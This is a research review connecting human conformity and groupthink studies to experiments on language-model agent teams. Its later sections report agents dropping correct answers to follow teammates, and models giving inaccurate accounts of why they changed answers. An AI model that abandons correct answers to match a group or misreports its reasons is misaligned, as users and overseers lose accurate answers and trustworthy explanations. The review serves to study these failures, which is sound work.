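In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) reported what the students told him afterwards. Some had quickly decided that they were wrong and the group was right. Others yielded so as not to spoil his results, or because they took their disagreement as a sign of some defect in themselves that they had to hide. Many suspected that the others were just following the first speaker, but went along anyway. The students who thought the group was right had internalized its answer, at least for the moment, while those hiding a supposed defect were complying.

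People may conform because they take others' answers as evidence, which psychologists call informational influence, or because they want approval, which is called normative influence. If fear of disapproval caused all the errors in Asch's experiments, privacy should remove them. Asch had 14 students arrive "late" and write down their answers while the rest spoke aloud. They erred on 12.5% of the trials, about a third of the usual rate. Asch acknowledged that he had too few students to establish the difference statistically. He also noted that the answers were not fully private, because all but one of the students assumed that the experimenter would compare their answers with the majority's.

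Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, pooled 133 experiments that used Asch's line task, with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. On average, participants erred on 29% of the trials on which the majority was wrong. The mean effect was 0.92 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.96), where the standard deviation measures how much the people under pressure differed from one another. Results varied so much between experiments that Bond and Smith had to remove 38 before the rest were consistent, but this only changed the mean effect to 0.90.

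Conformity was higher in countries that value the group over the individual, and in American experiments it fell by about 0.08 of a standard deviation per decade, after adjustment for differences in procedure. In 2023, Franzen and Mader ran what FORRT's *Conformity* describes as a close replication. Their participants still erred about a third of the time, or a quarter when they earned money for correct answers.

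Bond (2005), in *Group Size and Conformity*, compared 125 experiments and found effects of broadly similar size whether or not participants believed the majority would learn their answers, which casts some doubt on the drop that Asch saw. But only 15 of the experiments used private answers, and most of those put participants in separate booths, so privacy usually came with physical separation. Insko and colleagues varied privacy directly in an experiment with 203 students judging colours, and found less conformity in private. Comparisons within one experiment are usually more reliable than comparisons between laboratories, so privacy probably reduces conformity, though a good part of the conformity seems to remain. In the booth experiments, private conformity also grew with the size of the majority, as expected if people treat each additional answer as more evidence.

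Friendship matters less than Janis's theory suggests. In Asch's experiment, the students who most often faced friends and acquaintances had the lowest error rate of his three groups, 33.4%, though the difference was not significant. Bond and Smith found little difference between friends and strangers in American studies, but less conformity when the majority belonged to a different group from the participant. This fits Baron's emphasis on identification better than Janis's emphasis on warmth. The pattern may not hold everywhere, since Williams and Sogon found much more conformity among friends than among strangers in Japan.

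According to Spears, the psychologist John Turner argued that Asch's students were troubled because they expected all people to see the lines the same way. If so, a student could be influenced by the majority without caring about the particular people in the room.

### What one dissenter changes

The number of opponents matters less than whether they all agree. In Asch's variations, students erred on 3.6% of trials when facing one opponent, 13.6% when facing two, and 31.8% when facing three. Larger majorities, of up to 15 people, never raised the rate above 37.1%. But when one other person gave correct answers, students erred only a quarter as often as they did against a unanimous majority.

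An ally helped students resist the majority even when the ally was wrong. When Asch told one person to choose a line even further from the truth than the majority's, students erred on only 9% of the trials. A student who saw the others disagree no longer had to contradict a unanimous group to trust his own eyes. He could see that people made mistakes and that someone could disagree with the group.

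The effect depended on the ally staying and continuing to disagree with the majority. In one version the ally answered correctly for six trials and then joined the majority, and the students' errors rose to about the level of those who had never had an ally. In another, he left for an appointment with the dean, and errors rose less sharply.

One of Janis's remedies is to ask every member to voice doubts, and these results suggest why even one dissenter might help. But Asch's groups did not discuss their reasons, and the students had no decision to carry out afterwards. Asch also told the majority not to argue with the student, whereas an adviser who contradicts a president can expect the others to argue back.

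### Doubters who think they are alone

Janis's illusion of unanimity is a case of pluralistic ignorance, in which people believe in a majority that does not exist. The students in Asch's experiments, by contrast, faced people who all gave the same answer.

Schanck based his 1932 account on Elm Hollow, his name for a small rural community in New York State where he had lived. Residents publicly supported their church's ban on card playing and alcohol, but some of them played cards and drank with him in private. They took their neighbours' public opinions at face value, though they knew their own were partly for show. Schanck observed only one village, so his study shows that the pattern can occur but not how common it is.

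Later experiments have looked at why people misread silence. In 1987, Dale Miller and Cathy McFarland gave students a deliberately confusing article and told them they could ask for help if they had serious trouble understanding it. Nobody asked. Fear of looking foolish held each student back, but each assumed that the others, who hadn't asked either, had understood the text. People seem to think that embarrassment affects them more than others, so they attribute their own silence to shyness and other people's to confidence.

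Deborah Prentice and Miller found a similar gap at Princeton in 1993. Students rated their own comfort with drinking on campus at about 5 on an 11-point scale and estimated the average student's at about 7, so as a group they overestimated how comfortable they were. Over a term, the men's own attitudes moved towards the norm they had imagined, which means a mistaken belief about the majority can eventually become true. The women's attitudes did not move this way.

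Borsari and Carey pooled 23 studies of this kind in a 2003 meta-analysis and found that students consistently think their peers drink more, and approve of drinking more, than they do themselves. Part of the gap may come from people understating their own drinking. The estimate also concerns students' beliefs about a campus of thousands, which is a different setting from five advisers meeting face to face.

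The study closest to Janis's subject is a 2005 survey by James Westphal and Michael Bednar of outside directors at medium-sized American companies. When a company was performing badly, directors tended to underestimate how many of their colleagues shared their worries about its strategy. The more they underestimated this, the less likely they were to raise their concerns, and the more likely the company was to keep its failing strategy. The survey measured directors' private views while they still held office, which Janis could not do for his cases. However, it cannot rule out every other reason for silence, and directors may have misremembered how worried they were.

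### Facts that only one member knows

A group can also miss information that nobody is trying to suppress. Suppose three people must choose between two candidates, Ann and Ben. Ann has six strengths and Ben has three, all equally important. Everyone knows all of Ben's strengths, but each person knows only two of Ann's, with no overlap. Each person therefore sees three reasons to choose Ben and two to choose Ann, and prefers Ben. If they pooled what they knew, they would see that Ann is better. Researchers call this arrangement a hidden profile.

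Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the method in 1985, when they asked groups of four students to choose a student president from three candidates. When every member had all the information, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. When the same information was divided so that each member's share favoured another candidate, only 18% did. The groups could have pieced together all the information by talking, but they mostly discussed what everybody already knew.

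Chance explains part of this. If each member has a probability p of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all n members comes up with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each of four members independently has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to everyone comes up 76% of the time, and a fact known to only one person comes up 30% of the time. Many of the facts that Leana counted as self-censored could therefore have gone unmentioned even though nobody was hiding them.

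Group members' early preferences can also keep them from making the right choice, even when they have all the facts. In 2003, Tobias Greitemeyer and Stefan Schulz-Hardt gave people an incomplete set of facts that pointed to the wrong choice, then let them read all the facts in the record of a supposed group discussion. Most stayed with their first preference because they judged the facts that supported it to be more accurate and important. They never met a group, so this effect doesn't require social pressure. Other experiments have found that people rate one another as more capable when they mention things the others already know, which gives them a social reward for repeating shared facts.

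In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled 65 hidden-profile studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned more of their shared facts than of their unshared ones, by about two standard deviations. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had full information. Groups that brought out more of their unshared facts made better decisions. The results did not differ between groups that met in person and groups that communicated through computers.

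Disagreement helps here too. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) gave a hidden profile about four job candidates to 135 groups of three. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate beforehand almost never found the right one. Groups whose members disagreed did better, even when nobody had started with the right candidate, and better still when someone had. They discussed the candidates more intensively and, to some extent, considered the facts in a more balanced way. Mistaken dissenters were useful, as in Asch's experiment, but here they helped the group learn something none of its members knew, rather than freeing people to say what they could already see.

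These results are strong evidence of how groups handle a hidden profile, but they do not show how often real groups face one, because researchers choose the facts so that the shared ones mislead. In many real decisions, the shared facts point to the right choice, so a group that talks mainly about them loses little. The participants in these experiments are also mostly students who have just read the material. An experienced adviser who knows that she is the only expert on Cuban air defences may be more likely to bring them up.

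### Rules that require everyone to agree

In 1993, Tatsuya Kameda and Shinkichi Sugimori studied whether requiring unanimity makes a group persist with a bad decision. Japanese students made a choice as a group, learned that it was going badly, and then decided whether to continue. Groups that had to be unanimous were more likely to stick with the failing choice than groups that decided by majority. This resembles one of the defects Janis described, the failure to re-examine the preferred choice. Members of the unanimous groups may have been reluctant to reopen an agreement they had worked hard to reach and had all endorsed.

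Requiring a unanimous vote to drop a plan can also keep a bad plan going, even when no one tries to persuade anyone. Suppose each member of a group of three independently has a 70% chance of wanting to drop the plan. All three will want to drop it 34% of the time, and at least two will 78% of the time. The group would therefore keep the plan 66% of the time under a unanimity rule and 22% of the time under majority rule, even though its members are equally willing to admit a mistake in both cases.

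Requiring unanimity can improve the first decision, though. In research published in 1983, Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington showed a filmed murder trial to 69 mock juries. Juries that had to be unanimous deliberated longer and examined the evidence more thoroughly than those that needed only eight or ten of their twelve members to agree. The latter tended to stop soon after they had the votes, so dissenters had less chance to be heard.

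The two findings are compatible. A unanimity rule gives every dissenter a veto, so the others have to listen while the group is still choosing. Once the group has chosen, any member can use the same veto to block a change. The evidence for this second effect comes mainly from a few experiments, and there is no pooled estimate comparable to those for conformity or hidden profiles.

### Uniform error without any pressure

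A group can settle on a wrong answer even when every member reasons well and none fears the others. Economists call this an information cascade. Two 1992 papers set out the theory, one by Abhijit Banerjee and the other by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch.

Suppose each member of a team must pick one of two suppliers. Only one is honest, and at the start both are equally likely to be. Each member has one piece of private evidence, which points to the honest supplier two times in three, independently of everyone else's. They choose in turn, seeing the earlier choices but not the evidence behind them. Everyone wants to pick the honest supplier, and a member whose total evidence is balanced follows their own private evidence.

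The first member follows her own evidence. The second does the same, because if his evidence contradicts her choice, the two cancel out and the rule for ties applies. Their choices therefore reveal what evidence each has. The probability that both pick the dishonest supplier is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.

A third member has evidence that points the other way. Each piece of evidence is worth odds of 2 to 1, so the two earlier choices together give odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the supplier the first two members picked. Her own evidence reduces this to 2 to 1, so she should follow them.

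Counting cases gives the same answer. Of every 27 teams, on average, the first two members will both choose correctly in 12 and both choose wrongly in three. The third member's evidence will contradict their choices in four of the 12 teams and two of the three. So when her evidence contradicts two matching choices, those choices are right in four cases out of six. Following them is her best policy, even though she gives up the right answer in the other two cases.

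The fourth member sees three matching choices, but he learns nothing from the third, because the third member would have made the same choice whatever her evidence was. He is therefore in the same position as she was. He follows too, as does everyone after him, so a hundred unanimous choices can be based on two pieces of evidence.

If the first two members choose differently, their choices cancel and the third member starts over. Each start leads to a correct cascade with probability 4/9, a wrong one with probability 1/9, and another start with probability 4/9. In a long enough line, the chance of ending in a wrong cascade is therefore (1/9) ÷ (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5. A member who ignored everyone else would be wrong a third of the time, so following others helps each person. But it hurts the team because the later members' evidence is never used. The table compares this with a team whose members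 vote at the same time, each on their own evidence.

| Members | Majority is wrong when members choose in turn | Majority is wrong when members vote independently |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% | 26% |
| 9 | 21% | 14% |
| 25 | 20% | 4% |

A member can stop a wrong cascade by giving her evidence along with her choice. If the third member follows the first two but says her own information points the other way, a fourth member whose information agrees with hers has two pieces of evidence on each side and can rely on his own information. Withholding doubts does as much harm here as in Janis's committees, but members don't do it out of loyalty or fear.

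Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory of information cascades in 1997. Each participant saw one ball drawn from a hidden urn, then guessed in turn which of two urns it came from, with a cash payment for a right guess. Cascades, in which people follow earlier guesses regardless of their own evidence, formed in 87 of the 122 rounds in which they were possible. In 2010, Georg Weizsäcker pooled 13 such experiments and found that people follow others less than they should. When following would have paid better than trusting their own evidence, participants earned only 53% of the possible winnings, about what they would have made by guessing at random.

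Weizsäcker's participants trusted their own weak evidence when others knew more, which is nearly the reverse of Asch's result, where students followed others on a matter they could see clearly for themselves. One likely reason is that Asch's majority sat in the same room and seemed certain, while participants in cascade experiments see only a row of guesses. People's reliance on their own evidence also makes cascades form less easily than the theory predicts. Cascades should be rarer still in committees whose members explain their reasons instead of stating only their conclusions.

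### How strong each part is

A strong grade in the table means many experiments agree on the direction of a process and someone has pooled their results. A moderate grade means several good studies agree but leave an important gap, and a limited grade means the evidence is thin or mixed. The table also includes group polarization and directive leadership, whose evidence is covered in earlier sections. The last column lists what triggers each process. Software agents on a team see one another's answers whenever their designers allow it, so a process that needs only exposure could carry over to them. A process that needs a wish to belong or a fear of sanction could carry over only if agents behave as though they had such motives.

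| Process | Closest part of Janis's model | Evidence from people | What the mechanism needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity to a unanimous majority | Pressure toward uniformity | Strong: 133 experiments, average effect 0.92 | Exposure is enough for part of it; fear of sanction probably adds more when answers are public |
| Pluralistic ignorance | Illusion of unanimity, self-censorship | Moderate: strong for misjudged norms, thinner for decision-making groups | Fear of embarrassment or sanction, plus exposure to others' silence |
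| Neglect of unshared facts | Poor information search, selective bias | Strong: 65 studies, though researchers build the misleading pattern in | Only exposure to shared facts and early preferences; a wish to look capable may add to it |
| Persistence under a unanimity rule | Failure to re-examine the preferred choice | Limited: few experiments, and unanimity can improve the first decision | The rule itself; neither belonging nor fear |
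| Information cascades | Illusion of unanimity | Moderate: the logic is sound, but people follow others less than it predicts | Only exposure to others' answers without their reasons |
| Group polarization | Overestimation of the group | Strong for the shift in opinion, weak as a sign of bad judgment | Exposure to one-sided arguments; a wish to match the group adds to it |
| A leader who states a preference early | Lack of impartial leadership | Moderate: fairly consistent experiments with student groups | Unsettled: compliance suggests fear of sanction, but exposure to the leader's answer may be enough |

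## When language-model agents converge, is conformity the cause?

When five copies of a language model discuss a question and finish with the same answer, conformity is only one possible cause. Copies of one model learned from the same text, so they may all have started with the same answer. A model may also change its answer just because someone asks again, even without new information. An agent may treat its teammates' answers as evidence, as an accountant might on hearing that four colleagues reached a different total. Or it may conform, as some of Asch's students did, and switch merely because most of the team holds another answer, however likely that answer is to be wrong.

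Language-model agents can converge because they use teammates' answers as evidence, follow a majority for its own sake, share training, or face repeated questioning. Only the first two are conformity, and only following a majority for its own sake resembles the striving for agreement that Janis described. Researchers can separate these causes by controlling what each agent sees.

| Cause of agreement | Comparison that isolates it |
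|---|---|
| Similar training | Each agent answers once, before any discussion |
| Being asked again | The agent answers a second time without seeing its teammates' answers |
| Teammates' answers or reasons as evidence | The agent sees only the answers, or the answers with reasons, and the researcher varies how good they are |
| The majority as such | The answers stay the same, and the researcher changes something that has no bearing on whether they are right, such as a group label |

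Few experiments make all four comparisons. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) points out that much earlier research used questions with correct answers, where following teammates can be a reasonable way to find the truth.

### Agreement before any discussion

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, to teams of five copies of one model. They recorded each agent's answer before it saw the others'. All five agents already agreed on 79% of the questions with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, and on 97% with the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Discussion could create agreement only on the remaining questions.

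The GPT-4o agents ran at temperature zero, which makes a model pick its most probable next word almost every time, so copies should often agree, and their agreement is not a sign that they are right. Agents running Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, disagreed on only 67 of the 4,900 questions.

Different models tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of combining them in a team. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of the 15 got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but it was often outvoted.

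Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.77 on average. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations between 0.1 and 0.3. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. Depending on the data set, errors correlated at 0.73 to 0.91 between two answers from the same model and at 0.37 to 0.60 between answers from different models. Mixing models removes some of the shared error but leaves much of it.

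Using better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they were more likely to agree if they were more accurate or came from the same company. A team of strong models could all give the same wrong answer without exchanging any messages. Such a team would also have no dissenter to learn from, unlike the groups that did better in the hidden-profile experiments.

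### What BenchForm measured

BenchForm is an often cited test of conformity in language models. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, built it from 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. In the baseline protocol, a model answers each question alone. In the other four, it answers after six teammates, whose answers the researchers write in advance.

| Protocol | What the six teammates do | Change that counts | Rate in the largest models |
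|---|---|---|---|
| Correct guidance | Give the right answer | Wrong to right | 29% to 56% in three of the five |
| Wrong guidance | Give the same wrong answer | Right to wrong | 23.5% on average |
| Trust | Answer correctly in earlier rounds, then wrongly | Right to wrong | 31.3% on average |
| Doubt | Answer wrongly in earlier rounds, then correctly | Right to wrong | 47.2% on average |

The researchers tested 11 models, all now old: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and versions of the open models Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2. The averages combine very different results. When given wrong guidance, the smallest Qwen2 model dropped 95.3% of its correct answers and the largest dropped 28.9%. The largest Llama 3.1 model dropped 10.0% and GPT-4o dropped 24.4%.

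The Doubt protocol produces the highest average, but it does not measure conformity. In the last round the teammates are right, and the model gives a wrong answer instead of agreeing with them, perhaps because they had been wrong before. Asch studied the opposite mistake, agreeing with a group that is wrong.

BenchForm also has no control in which a model answers again alone. Some correct answers would turn into wrong ones on a second try even without teammates. Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o each question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, three times, and 22.4% of the pairs of answers disagreed. BenchForm's questions are different, so this figure cannot be subtracted from GPT-4o's 24.4%. Random variation cannot easily explain why GPT-4o's rate rose to 37.9% when its teammates had been right in earlier rounds. Some of the change in BenchForm is probably a response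 to teammates, but the design cannot show how much.

A model's own explanation is a poor guide to why it changed its answer. Weng and colleagues picked 514 cases of apparent conformity and asked the model why it had given its answer. Llama 3 70B acknowledged the others' influence in 160 of 254 cases and the largest Qwen2 in only 7 of 260, although both had changed their answers after seeing their teammates' answers.

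### Changes that happen without teammates

Hao and colleagues supplied the missing control. They took 1,040 MMLU-Pro questions on which the five GPT-4o agents had disagreed, giving 5,200 agent-question pairs. Starting from the same first answer, each agent answered again in three separate conditions: reconsidering alone, seeing its teammates' answers, and seeing their answers and reasoning.

| What the agent did | Pairs | Share |
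|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer when it reconsidered alone | 1,923 | 37.0% |
| Kept its answer alone, but adopted a teammate's after seeing the answers | 960 | 18.5% |
| Kept its answer in both conditions, but adopted a teammate's after also seeing the reasoning | 487 | 9.4% |
| Changed in some other way | 143 | 2.8% |
| Never changed | 1,687 | 32.4% |

The researchers reserve the term "strict conformity" for the 960 pairs in the second row, which make up 29.3% of the pairs in which the agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone. Without that control, they would have counted 2,436 changes after agents saw their teammates' answers, but in 1,342 of those cases the agent also changed its answer when it reconsidered alone.

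Teammates also sometimes keep an agent from changing its answer. Of the 1,923 agents that changed alone, 581 kept their first answer when they could see what the others had said. Another 1,094 agents changed only when they could see the others' answers, so the net increase was 513 changes, or about 10% of the pairs. Chance accounts for some of the changes in both directions, because each condition was a single call. For the same reason, the 960 conforming pairs probably include some that would have changed alone on another try, and the 1,923 probably include some that teammates would have persuaded anyway.

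How often a model changes its answers when working alone depends heavily on the model and on the wording of the prompt. When reconsidering the disputed questions alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers and a December 2025 version of Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Qwen3-Plus changed fewer, 47.8%, when it saw its teammates' answers. On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to "answer again" and 16.7% when asked to "reconsider". An experimenter who uses "reconsider" only in the discussion condition could mistake the word's effect for conformity.

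Discussion did not make the team's final answers more accurate. The majority vote of the five GPT-4o agents was right on 77.35% of all 4,900 questions whether they had reconsidered alone or read one another's reasoning. Reading the reasoning corrected 107 wrong majority answers but made 107 right ones wrong, and the team used 57% more tokens, the units of text a model processes.

### Evidence, reasons or numbers

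To test what sways an agent that does follow its teammates, Hao and colleagues took 250 wrong answers that GPT-4o had kept when it reconsidered alone, then showed the agent invented answers from four teammates, without reasons. The agent reached the right answer 5.6% of the time when no teammate was right, 14.0% when one was right and the other three shared a wrong answer, 61.2% when two were right, and 89.2% when three were right.

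This looks like counting votes. Three matching answers are good evidence if each teammate is more likely to be right than wrong and they err independently. But agents built on the same model do not err independently, so three matching answers may be worth little more than one. An agent that counts them as three overrates its evidence, like someone who treats every choice in an information cascade as independent evidence.

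The agents responded to more than the number of teammates who agreed with them. Hao and colleagues compared agents with equal numbers of teammates on their side and found that they moved from a wrong answer to an available right one about nine percentage points more often than from a right answer to a wrong one, perhaps because the right answers looked more plausible. The number of teammates who agreed still mattered a great deal. Agents dropped a correct answer 68.4% of the time when no teammate shared it, but 6.3% of the time when three did.

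A mistaken argument can mislead an agent even without pressure from a majority. In another experiment, the researchers selected 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, told each agent that it had previously given the correct answer, and showed it a single teammate with a wrong one. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64.4% of the time when the teammate gave no reason and 87.0% of the time when the teammate gave a plausible but mistaken argument. With the argument, the rate rose from 20.0% to 37.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23.4% to 54.4% for Qwen3-Plus. The rates would be lower in ordinary discussion, since the cases were chosen to be vulnerable.

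Debate experiments often confound the number of agents on a side with the arguments they make. In *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran over 2,500 debates on subjects such as basic income and the death penalty. A GPT-4o agent, instructed to stay neutral, picked the more persuasive debater after each round. When all debaters ran on equally large models, the neutral agent sided with the proposal in 64% of rounds if two debaters argued for it and one against, and in 39% if one argued for it and two against. But two debaters also make twice as many arguments as one. When one debater on a large model argued for the proposal against two on a small model, the neutral agent sided with the single debater in 66% of rounds, so better arguments could outweigh greater numbers.

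Newer models still respond to others' answers. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six current models: GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled a blank in a sentence 100 times, which showed the words it preferred and how often it used them. It then chose between two of the possible words, with two unlikely ones added as fillers. It did this 100 times alone and 100 times after reading that other participants had all picked the word it chose less often.

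The researchers compared the two sets of 100 answers, so the model's ordinary variation could not be mistaken for conformity. When the other participants picked a word that the model sometimes wrote on its own, one participant raised that word's share of the model's choices by 22 percentage points on average, and ten raised it by 49. With ten participants, the increase ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Five participants had nearly the same effect as ten, much as larger majorities added little in Asch's experiments.

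Some words fitted the sentence but had not appeared in any of the model's 100 answers. When ten participants gave such a word, the model chose it 30 points more often if its meaning was close to that of the model's favourite, and no more often if its meaning was far away. A model that simply followed majorities should have chosen the distant words too. The result suggests that the group's answer mostly settles choices that are already nearly tied for the model. The evidence is narrow because it comes from ten sentences and invented participants, on a task where several words can be right.

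### Replaying human discussions

A comparison with people can show whether agents converge more than a human group would. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used recorded discussions of the Wason card task. People see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and must choose which to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Many people miss the correct answer, which is to turn over every card showing a vowel or an odd number.

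Shao replayed 100 human groups with one agent for each participant. Each agent had to start from its participant's first answer because current models solve the puzzle far more often than people do. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash in a chat mode and in a reasoning mode, where the model works through the problem before replying.

The measured rate of agreement in the human groups depends on how one counts members who said little. About a fifth of participants never posted a message, and the original records keep their last selection as if it were a final answer.

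| How human agreement is counted | Groups | All members agree |
|---|---|---|
| Last recorded selection of every member | 100 | 24.0% |
| Answers that members actually submitted | 98 | 52.0% |
| Only members who posted a message | 100 | 57.0% |
| Only groups in which everyone posted | 45 | 51.1% |

The groups in which everyone posted give the fairest comparison, because the agents almost always spoke. Agents replaying those 45 groups were unanimous 85.2% of the time in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the results, but comparing submitted answers gives nearly the same gaps, 34 and 44 percentage points.

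Shao then hid the agents' messages and had them answer separately. In chat mode, agreement fell from 87.0% to 31.0%, so most of it depended on the agents seeing what the others wrote. In reasoning mode, it fell only from 100% to 91.0%. Those agents had been assigned different answers from real people, but most abandoned them and solved the puzzle on their own. During the discussion, 17.1% of the agents in reasoning mode kept their assigned answer throughout, compared with 34.6% in chat mode.

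Letting agents see one another's messages also raised the share of groups that agreed on a wrong answer, from 4.7% to 32.0% in chat mode and from zero to 11.7% in reasoning mode. In chat mode, agreement on the right answer rose too, from 26.3% to 55.0%, so discussion spread both right and wrong answers.

When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with the words "maple", "birch", "lantern" and "candle", the agents in reasoning mode still agreed 98.7% of the time, but 74.0% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. We can't say whether the agents misled one another or made the same mistake separately, because Shao did not hide the messages in this version. By contrast, when agents replayed five small-group discussions about the ethics of using AI in hiring, a question with no correct answer, they held on to their assigned opinions more stubbornly than the people had. Five groups are far too few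 to establish a rule, but the result is a reason not to assume that agents always agree more than people.

### How the size of a group changes the outcome

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied agents that converge because the task rewards them for it. In each encounter, two agents drawn at random from a population each choose one of two words, such as "short" and "tall", and then see each other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent keeps a record of its last five encounters. Agents don't see what the majority has chosen, and they are not instructed to reach agreement across the whole population.

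The researchers used GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, models from 2024 and 2025. An encounter can leave an agent with one of four combinations of words, so the possible records of up to five encounters number

1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365.

For each record, they took the probability that the model would choose each word. This let them simulate very large populations without running the model every time, and they checked the method against direct runs.

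Populations often settled on a word that the agents' first choices did not predict. Some magnified a small initial preference, some developed a strong preference when the individual agents had none, and some reversed the agents' initial preference. For example, Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay" on their own, but populations of six or more tended to converge on "gay".

An invented example shows how a reversal can happen. Suppose agents first choose word A 60% of the time. In 36% of pairs both say A, in 16% both say B, and in 48% they differ. Agents that match keep their word. After a mismatch, an agent that said A keeps it 40% of the time, while an agent that said B switches to A 10% of the time. The share choosing A next is then

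0.36 + 0.48 × (0.40 + 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.48.

Option A lost its lead in one round, although every agent initially preferred it. The first choices do not reveal this tendency because it depends on how the model responds to a mismatch.

A few chance matches can decide the outcome in a small group, but in a large one chance averages out and the outcome depends on the model's typical response. GPT-4o populations choosing between "White" and "African" had no initial preference, yet those that agreed settled on "African" 60% of the time with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and every time with 1,000. Large Llama populations choosing between "old" and "young" failed to agree.

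These agents conformed by changing their words in response to what others said, but they also earned points for matching. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether an agent would abandon a correct answer to please a team. But it shows that a developer cannot predict a large group's choice by testing one agent or even a group of five.

### When ideas become alike

Agents also work on tasks where a team wants many different answers. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents write research proposals on 20 topics, with 50 separate discussions per topic in each setting. They measured variety mainly with the Vendi score, an estimate of how many distinct ideas a set contains. For 50 proposals, the score ranges from 1 if they are all identical to 50 if they are all entirely different. When five experts compared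 pairs of sets, the score matched their judgment of which set was more varied 87% of the time.

Groups of agents that all played early-career researchers produced the most varied proposals, scoring 8.08, while teams of experts from different fields produced the least varied, scoring 4.65. Groups led by a senior expert also produced similar ideas. Seniority alone does not explain this, because in groups without a hierarchy senior roles produced more varied proposals than junior ones. The experts' proposals were rated slightly better, at 8.50 out of 10 compared with 7.88, but DeepSeek-V3 gave the ratings and had also written most of the proposals.

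Adding agents raised the total score only slightly, from about 3.1 with three agents to 3.3 with seven, because the score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47. Initial variety was highest when agents wrote down their ideas before seeing anyone else's, and splitting a group into subgroups kept more criticism going later in the discussion.

The researchers conclude that the loss of variety comes mainly from how agents interact, and the differences between arrangements partly support this. But they measured variety among proposals from separate discussions, and agents in one discussion never saw another, so fifty groups with similar proposals cannot have copied one another. More likely, discussion leads each group towards ideas already typical of the model, and separate groups therefore end up with similar ones. GPT-5.1, a newer model, produced proposals within a narrow range whatever roles or arrangement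 the researchers gave it, which fits this explanation. Changing who talks to whom can reduce the loss of variety, but shared training seems to limit by how much.

### How much is left for a social explanation?

The MMLU-Pro results allow a rough estimate of how often agents switch to a teammate's answer when teams of identical agents answer questions with known answers. Five agents gave 24,500 first answers to the 4,900 questions. An agent could switch to a teammate's answer only where the team disagreed, so we can divide the number of switches on those questions by all 24,500 first answers.

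| Model | First answers the agent kept alone but changed to a teammate's | Share of all 24,500 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 960 | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-Plus | 169 | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 136 | 0.6% |

Adding the 487 GPT-4o agents that moved only after reading their teammates' reasoning raises GPT-4o's share to 5.9%. Most of the agreement existed before the discussion. These small shares include agents that used their teammates' answers as evidence, so, apart from errors from using single calls, they are closer to an upper limit on social pressure than an estimate of it.

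The test that comes closest to isolating social influence keeps the teammates' answers the same and changes only their group label. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open-weight models seven teammates all giving the same wrong answer. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time, compared with about 32% for people in Asch-type experiments. When the researchers assigned the model to a "blue" group, the rate was 16.4% if all the teammates were labelled blue and 4.2% if they were labelled green.

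A colour has no bearing on whether an answer is right, so an agent that weighed only evidence should have ignored it. The 12-point gap is good evidence that group membership affects these models' answers, which fits Baron's emphasis on identification. It does not show that a model wants to belong, because the model may have learned from human text that people discount what outsiders say. When the models had to reason before answering, the rate without labels fell to 6.7% and the gap between colours shrank to about three points.

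These figures suggest that social influence can explain little of the convergence when identical agents answer factual questions and reason first. It could explain more when agents start with different answers and reply without reasoning first, as in Shao's chat-mode replay, where seeing one another's messages raised agreement by 56 points. Developers often create those conditions on purpose by giving agents different roles or information. But these experiments recorded what agents answered after seeing their teammates' responses, and an agent that has changed its public answer may still give the old one when asked privately.

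## Do language-model agents keep their doubts to themselves?

When an agent posts the majority's answer, it may have changed its mind (internalization) or it may be holding back a different answer (compliance). The transcript looks the same in both cases, so researchers compare the agent's posted answer with its private one.

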